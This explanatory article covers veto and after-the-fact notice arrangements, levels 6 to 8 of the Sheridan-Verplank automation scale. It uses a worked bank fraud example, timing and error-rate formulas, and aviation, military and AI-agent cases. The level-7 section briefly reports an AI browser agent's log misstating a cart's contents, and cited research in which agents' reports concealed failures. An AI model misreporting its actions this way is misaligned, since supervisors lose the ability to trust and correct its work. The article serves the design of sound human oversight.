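# Veto and after-the-fact notice in the oversight of automated decisions: levels 6 to 8 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale

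## The ten-level scale and the arrangements in its middle

Veto and after-the-fact notice are two arrangements for human oversight of automated systems that can act by themselves. Under a veto arrangement, the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. Under after-the-fact notice, the system acts first and then always reports what it did. Under a third, related arrangement, notice on request, it reports only if someone asks. These are levels 6, 7 and 8 of a ten-level scale of automation that grew out of a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software in which a person and a program analyse data together, sorts its systems by the ten levels and finds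 only five in use. At the highest of the five, the system acts and then informs the user.

In these arrangements, the supervisor oversees the automated system and may be able to stop or correct it. The affected person is the one the system makes a decision about, such as a bank customer or benefit applicant, and is usually not the supervisor. Sheridan and Verplank had little reason to consider affected persons because the machines they studied worked on the sea floor.

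### Supervising a robot under water

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Such machines, called teleoperators, let a person see and handle things in a place where the person is not. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a report on a computer-aided arm at MIT, opens with a case that showed their promise. In 1966 a hydrogen bomb lay on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon off Palomares, Spain, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker. After that, Alvin kept its distance, and a remotely operated vehicle made the attachments and raised the bomb.

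Operating an arm by hand from the surface was slow, with divers working on average four times as fast as any teleoperator. Turbid water could also obscure the picture, and sensors or the control link could fail. Brooks and Sheridan wanted a vehicle that could then continue the task, stop, or return to the surface on its own. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes the 1978 report as saying that both the devices and the understanding needed to build robots that could do the whole job alone were still lacking.

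In supervisory control, the middle option, a person sets goals, watches while a computer carries out the work, and steps in when needed. William Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed the idea in 1967 for deep space, where signals take too long to travel for anyone to steer a robot arm by hand. Brooks and Sheridan explain that the idea was modeled on an office or workshop, where a human supervisor plans what subordinates will do, teaches them how, monitors the work, corrects it when it falls short, and otherwise trusts them to do it.

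The MIT arm, for example, could take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box at the press of one button. It gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution, pulled, and measured the force on its hand. Strong resistance meant that the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator made none of these small decisions, but watched and could take over by pulling on the control stick or halt everything with a stop button.

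This kind of watching is different work from steering. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes the 1978 report's distinction between two ways for a person and a computer to divide a task. They share control when they work on the task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A supervisor trades control: the machine has it most of the time, and the person takes it back now and then. Veto and notice are both rules for taking back control. A veto gives the supervisor time to do so before the machine acts, and a notice tells the supervisor afterwards that something may need correcting.

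### The ten levels

According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank devised the scale to show the steps between automated and not automated, because people at the time tended to think a system had to be one or the other. They did not mean the steps as guidance for designers. The original title, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, limits the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", a narrower scope than most later uses suggest. A level therefore describes how a person and a computer settle one decision. A large system makes many decisions and may settle each at a different level.

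*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) popularized the best-known version of the scale, a list with one line for each level. The table uses that list's wording for levels 5 to 9 and paraphrases the other levels. The right-hand column, added here, shows what each level leaves to the supervisor.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the supervisor |
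|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses among them and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or leaves it |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Must agree before anything happens (approval) |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | May stop the action in time (veto) |
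| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Always learns of the action afterwards (after-the-fact notice) |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | Learns of the action by asking (notice on request) |
| 9 | "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to" | Learns of the action if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

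Levels 5 and 6 differ in their default, which is what the system does if the supervisor does not respond. A level 5 system takes no action without approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the action. At level 7, the supervisor can no longer prevent the action and is only informed of it afterward.

At level 7 the computer "necessarily" reports what it did, so it has no choice about whether to report. At level 8 it reports only when asked, and at level 9 it decides what is worth reporting. The famous list joins levels 7 and 8 with "and", a small slip, since one system cannot both always report and report only on request. A version that Sheridan published in 1992, reprinted in Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*, correctly uses "or".

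The lowest levels also changed. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), in Sheridan and Verplank's own lowest levels the person did everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision. The later list starts with no computer help at all. Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, has a nine-level scale that drops the level at which the computer decides whether to report. "Level 9" can therefore mean different things in different versions, but levels 6, 7 and 8 have kept their positions.

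### How much time a veto allows

The wording of level 6 changed after 1978. In the original version, the computer selected an action and informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues print this phrase in an excerpt from the original table. They say they altered the excerpt by adding a clause from level 8 about telling the human afterwards, so that one example would show every element of the table. The words about time come from level 6 itself, and Johnson and colleagues quote them again when they discuss that level.

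The veto window is the time between the announcement of an action and its execution. Under the older wording, "plenty of time to stop it", the window must be long enough for the supervisor to respond. If a supervisor needs four minutes to understand an announcement and reach the controls, a system that allows one minute does not meet the description. The newer wording, "a restricted time to veto", means only that the window ends, so a window of two seconds fits it as well as a window of two days. The older wording also states that the computer informs the human. The newer one only implies this, since nobody can veto an action without having heard of it.

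The "restricted time" wording predates the 2000 paper, whose list later writers copy. It was already in Sheridan's 1992 list, as Inagaki's reprint shows. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay whose history of the field stops in 1985, gives a shorter, six-step scale in which the machine acts "at a particular time if the human does not disapprove". This wording sets a time for the action but doesn't specify whether the person has long enough to object. The 2014 scale uses the restricted time again. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, thus kept using the weaker wording for decades. No version specifies the length of the window in numbers, so two designers can both truthfully say they have built a level 6 system when only one has given the supervisor a usable chance to object.

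### What the one-line list left out

The 1978 table ran to three pages. Each level had a description and two columns, one for the human's steps and one for the computer's, with arrows between them to show which step led to which. Johnson and colleagues list the few steps it used: request options, get options, select action, approve action, start action, and tell. Only the computer did the telling, and only the human requested options. Johnson and colleagues infer from this an unstated assumption that the human starts the whole activity and has a duty to monitor it.

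The one-line list dropped the columns and the arrows. The computer is now the subject of nearly every line, and the person appears as someone who receives suggestions, time or information. Little is lost at levels 1 to 5, where it is obvious what the person must do, but more is lost at level 6. A working veto needs a supervisor who notices the announcement, judges it and sends a stop command before the window closes, and the one-line list includes only the window. The full table was also incomplete. Johnson and colleagues observe that it has no stop function, although stopping is the entire purpose of level 6, and they attribute the omission to simplification. The MIT arm had a stop button, so the engineers knew that a supervisor needs one.

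The short list has drawn much criticism, partly because it puts everything on a single line from human control to computer control. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" for that reason.

### Four stages of a decision

The main contribution of Parasuraman and colleagues was to divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

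Inagaki gives examples from aircraft. When sensors detect an engine fire during take-off, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, for instance 400 feet, or until some seconds have passed. This is automation of the first stage, because a machine filters what the pilots hear. A display that colours the terrain ahead red, amber or green according to its height belongs to the second stage. A collision-avoidance system that calls out "climb" belongs to the third, since it picks the manoeuvre but cannot carry it out. The pilots are supposed to begin the climb within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure that it is wrong. Inagaki therefore places the system at level 4.

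Aircraft designers have mostly kept the fourth stage at a low level of automation, and Inagaki doubts that this is always wise. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning of high ground and pulled up at once, but they forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Retracting the brake automatically when the pilots applied full thrust could have saved the aircraft, and Inagaki finds it hard to imagine why anyone would want full thrust with the speed brake extended. The basic case for letting automation act without waiting for approval is that sometimes the action is plainly right and there is no time to ask.

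Veto and notice concern the last two stages. A level 6 system announces an action after choosing it and before carrying it out, and the supervisor can veto the action in that interval. A notice comes after the action. Neither gives the supervisor control over the first two stages. If a machine has gathered and sorted the facts, the supervisor who receives an announcement or a report may see only the facts that the machine passed on. That can be true at level 5 as well, so the label "level 6" alone is little indication of how much a supervisor knows.

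### Consent, exception and the loop

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use a second pair of terms for this part of the scale. Under management by consent, which is level 5, the system needs explicit agreement before it acts. Under management by exception, the system acts by itself and the supervisor steps in only when something seems wrong. Level 6 is the usual example, but levels 7 and 8 also fit when the supervisor can still do something about an action afterward.

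Management by exception is older than computers. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", described an "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, a paper of 1903 that came out as a book in 1911. An assistant went through the reports from the factory floor and drew up a summary that pointed out departures from the usual figures, both good and bad, so the manager could deal with those instead of reading every report. The modern arrangement keeps this division of labour but does not always include the assistant, so a supervisor with a veto may have to find the exceptions alone, among announcements that all look alike.

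The other common vocabulary is based on a loop, the cycle of observing a situation, deciding, acting, and observing the result. A person is "in the loop" if the cycle cannot be completed without them, as at level 5, and "on the loop" if the system completes the cycle by itself while the person watches and can step in, as at level 6. Writers on autonomous weapons did much to spread the phrase "on the loop".

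These phrases are useful but rather loose. Engineers who study vehicles often use "the loop" to mean direct control, and de Winter and colleagues say that supervising takes a person out of it altogether. In that sense, an official who signs off on every decision a computer makes is out of the loop, although the other usage would count the official as in it. Sheridan thought the question of whether people should stay in the loop was badly put, because it offers two answers when there are many levels to choose from. With a level number, the reader at least knows what happens when the person stays silent.

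### A bank that blocks payments

One example illustrates all four arrangements. Suppose a bank runs a system that checks outgoing payments for signs of fraud. Every payment waits in a queue for an hour before the money leaves. The system gathers each payment's details, compares them with the customer's habits, and decides whether to block the payment. An analyst in the fraud department is the supervisor, and the customer who ordered the payment is the affected person.

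At level 5 the system blocks a suspect payment only if the analyst approves. If she does not answer within an hour, the payment goes through. At level 6 the system notifies her that it will block the payment in ten minutes, and does so unless she objects within that time, which is called the veto window. Even if the system flags the same payments at both levels, the results differ when she is away from her desk for an hour. At level 5 no payments are blocked while she is away, whereas at level 6 every payment flagged more than ten minutes before she returns is blocked.

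At level 7 the system blocks the payment at once and always sends her a report, whether or not she wants one. Level 8 also blocks the payment at once, but the system records the block in a log instead of sending a report. The log entry may contain the same facts, but she sees it only if she opens the log, and she may have no reason to do so until a customer complains.

In each case, "the human" in the scale is the analyst. None of the four levels specifies what the bank tells the customer, who may first learn about the block from a landlord who hasn't received the rent.

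## Acting unless vetoed

A veto arrangement requires the system to announce an intended action, wait before executing it, and proceed if the supervisor doesn't respond. The supervisor must also be able to stop the action during the wait. The announcement amounts to after-the-fact notice if it arrives together with the action, and it is only a warning if the supervisor can't stop the action.

The stop is the easiest part to get wrong. It has to reach whatever will carry out the action before the action starts. Suppose the bank's fraud system passes its blocks to a separate payment system five minutes before the veto window closes. If the analyst objects in those last five minutes, her screen changes but the block still goes ahead, so she has only half the displayed time to stop it.

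Inagaki's example of level 6 is a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. When the computer expects a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond within a short time, the computer takes control and pulls up by itself. This form of veto is unusual because the pilot prevents the computer's manoeuvre by performing it first. Inagaki does not describe a way to refuse the manoeuvre altogether, which a pilot who knew the warning was false might want to do. The bank's analyst can refuse, since her objection prevents the block.

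### Approval, veto and the stop button

Approval and veto can run on the same screen, with the same facts about the same proposed action. Only the default differs.

| Supervisor's view of the proposal | Under approval | Under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Says yes, and the action goes ahead | Says nothing, and the action goes ahead |
| Objects in time | No action | No action |
| Has none, and gives no answer | No action | The action goes ahead |

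Unlike a veto or after-the-fact notice, a stop button involves no announcement, so the supervisor has to discover the problem unaided, and by then the action is under way. For this reason, *LERA* (2026), a paper on building human judgement into automated systems, describes emergency stops as corrective rather than preventive. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that undoing the work of an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none. A veto avoids this problem because it stops the action before it starts.

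Timed vetoes do not seem to be a standard feature of AI agents. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents around language models, lists three common forms of human oversight: approval before consequential actions, review of the results afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. Delay may be part of the reason, since an agent that waited ten minutes before each of two hundred steps would spend more than a day waiting.

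### How long the window must be

The timing condition is that the window must be longer than the supervisor's four steps together:

window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the bank's analyst checks her screen every three minutes and needs 90 seconds to read a case, 20 seconds to decide and 10 seconds to enter an objection. She can then object to a single case within five minutes, so a ten-minute veto window is ample. But if she is in a half-hour meeting, the window can close before she sees the case. The time a supervisor takes to notice a case depends on what else she is doing, which the system's designer may know little about.

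Pilots have much less time for the same four steps when an engine fails during take-off. Inagaki estimates that they have one or two seconds to recognize the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abandon the take-off, and pull back the throttles. The rule is to stop below a certain speed, called V1, and from V1 onwards to continue and then make an emergency landing. But the cockpit display reads "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" from V1 onwards, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proposed that the display should read "Go" or "Abort" instead, which pilots can understand faster. In his experiments with two colleagues, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when the computer could also take over the decision.

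Nuclear regulators have worked out the timing condition in more detail. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began examining how much time operators need for safety actions, and when a plant should act automatically instead. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, operators of some reactors had to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe break, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. That limit was physical, whereas a bank can choose how long it allows for a veto, so it has less excuse for allowing too little time.

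NUREG-1852 (2007), a later NRC report on what plant staff do by hand after a fire, separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can diagnose the need for it and carry it out in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. The NRC therefore wants extra time on top of the demonstrated time, for problems such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or a failed first attempt. The distinction also applies to vetoes, although the report covers actions that people start. If the four steps take five minutes in the median case, a five-minute window is feasible but will be too short about half the time.

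Time is not the only thing that can fail. The researchers Curry and Gai proposed in 1976, according to a review of failure-detection research from the US research organization MITRE, that responding to a system failure consists of detecting it, identifying it and correcting it, and that errors can occur at each point. The chance that a supervisor stops a wrong action is likewise a product:

chance of stopping it = chance of seeing the announcement × chance of judging it wrong once seen × chance of finishing in time once judged wrong

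If the supervisor succeeds 90% of the time at each of the three steps, she stops 73% of wrong actions. At 80%, she stops about half. The weakest step limits the total, so a supervisor who sees only 30% of the announcements of wrong actions can stop at most 30% of those actions, however good her judgement. A supervisor who hurries to finish in time will probably also judge less well, so a longer window can improve her judgement as well as her chance of finishing in time.

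### When a veto beats approval

*LERA* rejects in principle letting a system act because no one has vetoed it, so on its view level 6 is a design fault. It requires human judgement before execution, with no way for the system to bypass it, and criticises most "human in the loop" arrangements because they can still execute without that judgement.

On the other hand, waiting for approval delays the work, and a veto lets the work go on without that wait while someone can still stop it. Inagaki describes a simulation that he, Furukawa and Niwa ran of the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 under various assumptions about how reliable the operators and the automation were. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. The operators were software models,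 so the results show how the levels compare if people behave as the models assume.

Whether that is worth the risk depends on the last row of the table above, because the two arrangements give the same result in the others. So consider only the proposals that the supervisor would leave unanswered under either arrangement. Let p be the share of them that are wrong. A right action gains B compared with doing nothing, and a wrong action loses L. Under approval nothing happens, so the gain is zero. Under veto every one of these actions goes ahead, and the average gain is

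(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + L). The veto is therefore better when

p < B / (B + L)

With B = 10 and L = 990, the limit is an error rate of 10/1,000, or 1%. At that rate, 1,000 unanswered proposals include 990 right actions, which gain 9,900, and ten wrong ones, which lose 9,900. At an error rate of 0.5%, acting unless vetoed produces a net gain of 5,000. At 2%, it produces a net loss of 10,000, so a system that is right 98% of the time is not accurate enough to act without a reply when an error loses 99 times as much as a right action gains.

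Eric Horvitz derived the general form of this threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft program. LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could open the calendar by itself. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, acting or not acting when the user did or did not want help, and found the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. In the terms used here, the program should act when its chance of being right is above L/(B + L), which is 99% in the example.

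Horvitz's threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then require a higher probability that the user wants it before acting. He also added a third option, asking the user first, which is best in a middle range of probabilities. LookOut therefore acted without asking when the probability was high and sought approval when it was lower. If the user did not answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A bank could likewise announce the blocks that are most likely to be correct, subject to a veto, and send the doubtful ones for approval.

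Inagaki's analysis of the take-off problem supports a similar mixture. He used a probabilistic model that includes false alarms, pilot errors and the harm from late decisions, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, but the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate, because there is no time left for a delay. At speeds in between, it depends on the situation.

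The formula doesn't specify whose losses count toward L. This matters because the bank sets the default, while the affected customer can bear most of the cost of a wrong block. Suppose blocking a real fraud saves 500 euros and a wrong block costs the bank 20 euros in staff time. The limit is then 500/520, so the bank should act on silence even if 95% of its unanswered blocks are wrong. But if a wrong block also causes the customer 480 euros' worth of trouble with a landlord, counting that loss raises L to 500 and lowers the limit to 50%.

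An approval that comes after an hour may still be worth something, while a veto that comes that late is worth nothing. The formula treats every unanswered proposal under approval as a complete loss of B, so it is somewhat biased toward the veto wherever a late action is nearly as good as a prompt one.

### What the formula leaves out

The share p is the error rate among unanswered proposals, which can differ greatly from the rate among all proposals, the one designers are more likely to know. Suppose five of a system's 1,000 proposals are wrong, a rate of 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit. The supervisor answers 800 of the proposals, mostly the easy ones, and those contain one error. The other 200 contain four, a rate of 2%, so the veto now does harm. People may well leave a case unanswered because it is confusing, or because it arrived during a crisis in which the system was also more likely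 to be wrong. But p could also be lower than the overall rate, if supervisors skip proposals that are obviously fine. An organization does not know p until someone has checked a random sample of the unanswered cases.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor checks proposals equally carefully under both arrangements. She may check less carefully under veto, because the work gets done even if she does nothing. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that she catches eight of them when she must approve but only five when she may veto. The three additional errors add a loss of 2,970 in the example above, and the system needs 297 correct actions taken on her silence to make up for it.

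The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017). Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that when the Tornado was hit, Patriot batteries were in an automatic mode that fired at incoming threats unless a human overrode it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes crews whose remaining job was to watch the engagement and override the system when its logic was mistaken, which people find hard to do adequately. It names unwarranted reliance on the automation as a main contributor to the accidents.

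Requiring a person to act does not fully solve the problem, though. After the Tornado, the Army introduced new safety measures intended to put humans firmly in control, and Breaking Defense notes that the F-18 was lost after that. Approval can also become a reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, warns that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The size of the attention effect therefore has to be measured in each setting. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) offers a fuller calculation that weighs the misses and false alarms of both the person and the machine, their consequences, and how common failures are. For a veto, the person's error rates would have to come from people working under a veto, not from people asked to approve.

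### One analyst and twenty announcements

Both difficulties get worse when announcements arrive faster than the supervisor can read them. The bank's analyst needs two minutes for each case, so she can review five in a ten-minute window. If the system announces twenty blocks at once, fifteen take effect unreviewed.

Her chance of seeing any given announcement is now 25%, so on average she can stop at most 25% of the wrong blocks. Even if she correctly judges 90% of the wrong blocks she sees and finishes 90% of those in time, she stops only about 20% of all wrong blocks. Completing five reviews is also feasible in the NRC's sense but not reliable, because the fifth ends exactly as the window closes and one telephone call would reduce the number to four.

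A longer window helps with a single burst. Twenty cases take her forty minutes, so a forty-minute window would be just long enough, and a block at the end of it would still come before the money leaves the bank. But if another twenty announcements arrive every ten minutes, the longer window only delays the failure. She can handle thirty cases an hour and the system produces 120, so three quarters of them pass unseen however long the window is. As Inagaki notes, engineers have long modelled an operator as a queue with a single server. Such a queue keeps growing when cases arrive faster than the server can handle them, but here the system removes each case whose window has run out by carrying out the action.

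The order in which she opens the cases also matters. If she always takes the oldest announcement first, she keeps opening cases that are about to expire and may run out of time halfway through. She would do better to start with the blocks that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm, if the system can identify them. If four of the five wrong blocks in a batch of twenty are among the first five she opens, she can stop at most 80% of the wrong blocks instead of 25%. But she then depends on the system's ranking and will not see a wrong block that the system rated with high confidence.

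Otherwise the bank has to hire three more analysts or announce fewer blocks. Switching to approval would not reduce the analysts' workload, and the fifteen unread cases would lapse, so any fraud among them would go through.

Some actions must happen too quickly for a veto window to be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in computer security, gives the example of cutting off a machine that is leaking data. It proposes that an accountable person set limits in advance on what the system may do at speed, and that these actions be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate and audited afterwards. Actions outside the limits would need approval or be unavailable to the system. This is more honest than a two-second veto, because the person decides when she has time to think and nobody pretends that she could have stopped the individual action.

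### What the interface must provide

Even with enough time and few enough cases, a supervisor may not find the control or know what it will do. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) examines this problem for automated systems in general, including self-driving cars and automatic lights. It defines an intervention as a user action that diverts a running automated system from its predefined behaviour. A veto fits this definition. Under the paper's six design principles, users should be able to predict what the system will do, see how they could intervene, try out an intervention safely, reverse both the system's actions and their own, do all this with little attention, and know who is in control of what.

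Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) extends these ideas to decisions about individual cases, such as fraud checks and stock orders. Its requirements come from older design rules, examples and argument. Herrmann states that they have not yet been derived from empirical studies, and that no complete intervention interface exists to test. Laboratory experiments are also difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers cannot easily reproduce. The requirements are therefore well-reasoned proposals, and some matter more for a veto than others.

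The supervisor needs enough information to decide whether to intervene and to foresee the effect of doing so. In one of Herrmann's examples, a factory system detects pressure fluctuations and infers that a pump needs replacing. Before the repair order goes out, somebody has to check whether the pump really might fail and whether replacing it is worth the cost. If the announcement reads only "Pump 7 will be replaced at 14:00", that person has time to veto the order but no basis for deciding whether to. She also needs the pressure readings, the price, and an idea of what will happen if she vetoes the replacement.

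The veto control has to be as easy to reach as an emergency stop, but it should cancel one action and leave the rest of the system running. People tend to avoid an emergency stop if it means a costly interruption and a slow restart. An analyst who had to shut down all fraud checks to release one customer's rent payment would probably let the block go ahead. People may also forget to turn a system back on. Herrmann describes how some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant because it reacts when cars merge closely in front of them, and occasionally forget to switch it on again, which raises the risk of accidents. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

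Herrmann also wants more choices than yes and no. A warehouse manager might delay an automatic order until a storm has passed, or change the quantity. Delay is the most valuable of these for a veto. An analyst with a doubt and thirty seconds left could put that one case on hold to get more time. But if she put every case on hold, every case would need her approval, and the system would no longer be acting unless vetoed.

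Being able to reverse actions matters because some wrong ones will get through. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate ordinary software, recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins to final actions. A recycle bin is a kind of veto arrangement. If the system tells the owner that it will permanently delete files after thirty days in the bin, the owner has thirty days to take them out.

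A veto fails if nobody notices the announcement, so it conflicts with the principle that users should spend little attention. Schmidt and Herrmann recognize a dilemma because people want a calm environment and feedback interrupts it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests matching the form of oversight to the stakes. Low-risk navigation may need only a log and a later check, while a payment or a deletion needs its own rule. The paper also recommends showing the user the plan before the agent starts anything consequential, which could let a supervisor veto one plan instead of forty separate steps.

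Herrmann wants the system to document interventions and their effects, with room for comments on the reasons. If analysts keep vetoing the same kind of block, somebody should change the system so that it stops proposing it. Where the system acts unless vetoed, the record should also show whether anyone opened the announcement. Otherwise the bank cannot tell whether an analyst read the case and agreed or nobody read it, and cannot work out the error rate on which its choice of default depends.

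Whether a veto is usable depends on the organization as well as the software. Herrmann writes that many employees will dare to reject a system's result only if their organization protects or even encourages such decisions. Managers have to decide who may intervene and under what conditions, and let staff know that an intervention will count in their favour. An analyst who has to justify every veto to her manager, but never has to justify letting a decision through, will soon learn that it is safer not to veto.

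## Acting first and informing afterwards

At level 7, after-the-fact notice, the system acts first and then "necessarily" informs the supervisor. It must report every action, so it reports a block with a very high fraud score as well as a doubtful one. If the bank's analyst has received no notice about a payment, the analyst can therefore conclude that the system has not blocked it. If the system could leave out blocks it rated as routine, an empty inbox might mean that it had blocked fifty payments, and mistakes made with high confidence would be the most likely to go unreported.

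Even when every action must produce a report, the report can be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study of an AI agent that operates a web browser. In one session, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures. It is therefore safer for the notice to come from the bank's payment system, which executes the block, than from the program that chose the block.

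Level 7 can be hard to distinguish from level 6. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft as an example of level 7, while Inagaki put such a system at level 6. The level depends on when the warning comes. If it comes early enough for the pilot to respond, he has something like a veto window. If the computer pulls up before he can respond, he only finds out afterwards.

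### What the supervisor can undo

The supervisor cannot prevent the action, only correct it afterwards, so her control is limited to what she can undo. *GoEX* (2024), a paper on software for running AI agents, calls this "post-facto validation", in which people judge the results of actions instead of overseeing the steps. To make the risk tolerable, it proposes an undo function and damage confinement, which limits the harm an action can do.

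In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). This yes-or-no definition leaves out the many actions that can be compensated for but not fully undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of an erroneous notification followed by a cancellation message. The cancellation compensates for the error, but the recipient has still read both messages.

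Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest a rule for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
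| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone |

The level 7 rule applies only to the restorable class, which has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The bank's block can meet all three conditions for the first hour, while the payment would have been waiting in the queue anyway. It fails the third once the landlord notices that the rent is missing.

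The number of actions that pass such a test is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 31 restorable and 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated only two tools in the sample restorable. The two sets of labels differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change.

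Actual use looks less alarming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions by agents built on its models, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions for which a notice would come too late. A count of tools and a count of calls can differ and both be right, because an agent may have a tool that deletes a database and hardly ever use it. Anthropic's model Claude rated the calls one at a time, so it could not see whether a series of harmless calls added up to something permanent.

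Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In every trial, this erased both the agent's edit and the second writer's work. A more careful method, which compared and merged the versions, kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In Git, which many programmers use to track versions of their code, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's in place. If a notice goes unread for a week, other people can build on the mistake in that time, and a simple undo may then destroy their work.

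Many systems cannot undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability it found, and rollback of outside effects such as payments as even rarer. When an agent acts, it has to record the information needed to reverse the action, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that information afterwards.

### What a late correction costs

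Correcting a wrong action can prevent only the harm that has not yet happened, so a later correction saves less. In the earlier example, a wrongly blocked payment costs the bank 20 euros in staff time and causes the customer 480 euros' worth of trouble with the landlord. The bank cannot recover the staff time, but the customer's trouble builds up at 40 euros a day for twelve days. Releasing the payment stops the trouble from growing but does not undo what has already happened.

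Let I be the irreversible part, R the part that an immediate correction would save, D the cost of each day's delay, and t the number of days before correction. A corrected error costs I + D × t, as long as D × t has not yet reached R. An uncorrected error costs I + R. If the supervisor corrects a share q of the errors, then

average loss = I + q × D × t + (1 − q) × R

If the analyst corrects 80% of wrong blocks after three days, the average loss is 20 + 96 + 96 = 212 euros. Correcting all of them after three days would lower it to 140 euros, and correcting the same 80% immediately would lower it to 116 euros. In this case, the bank gains more from correcting blocks sooner than from correcting more of them.

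The average loss can replace L in the threshold for acting without a reply, B/(B + L). At level 7 every action goes ahead, so p becomes the error rate among all actions. If blocking a real fraud again saves 500 euros, correction raises the limit on p from 50% to about 70%, because L falls from 500 to 212 euros. Good correction thus justifies a less accurate system, which favours the bank because its customers bear 192 of the 212 euros.

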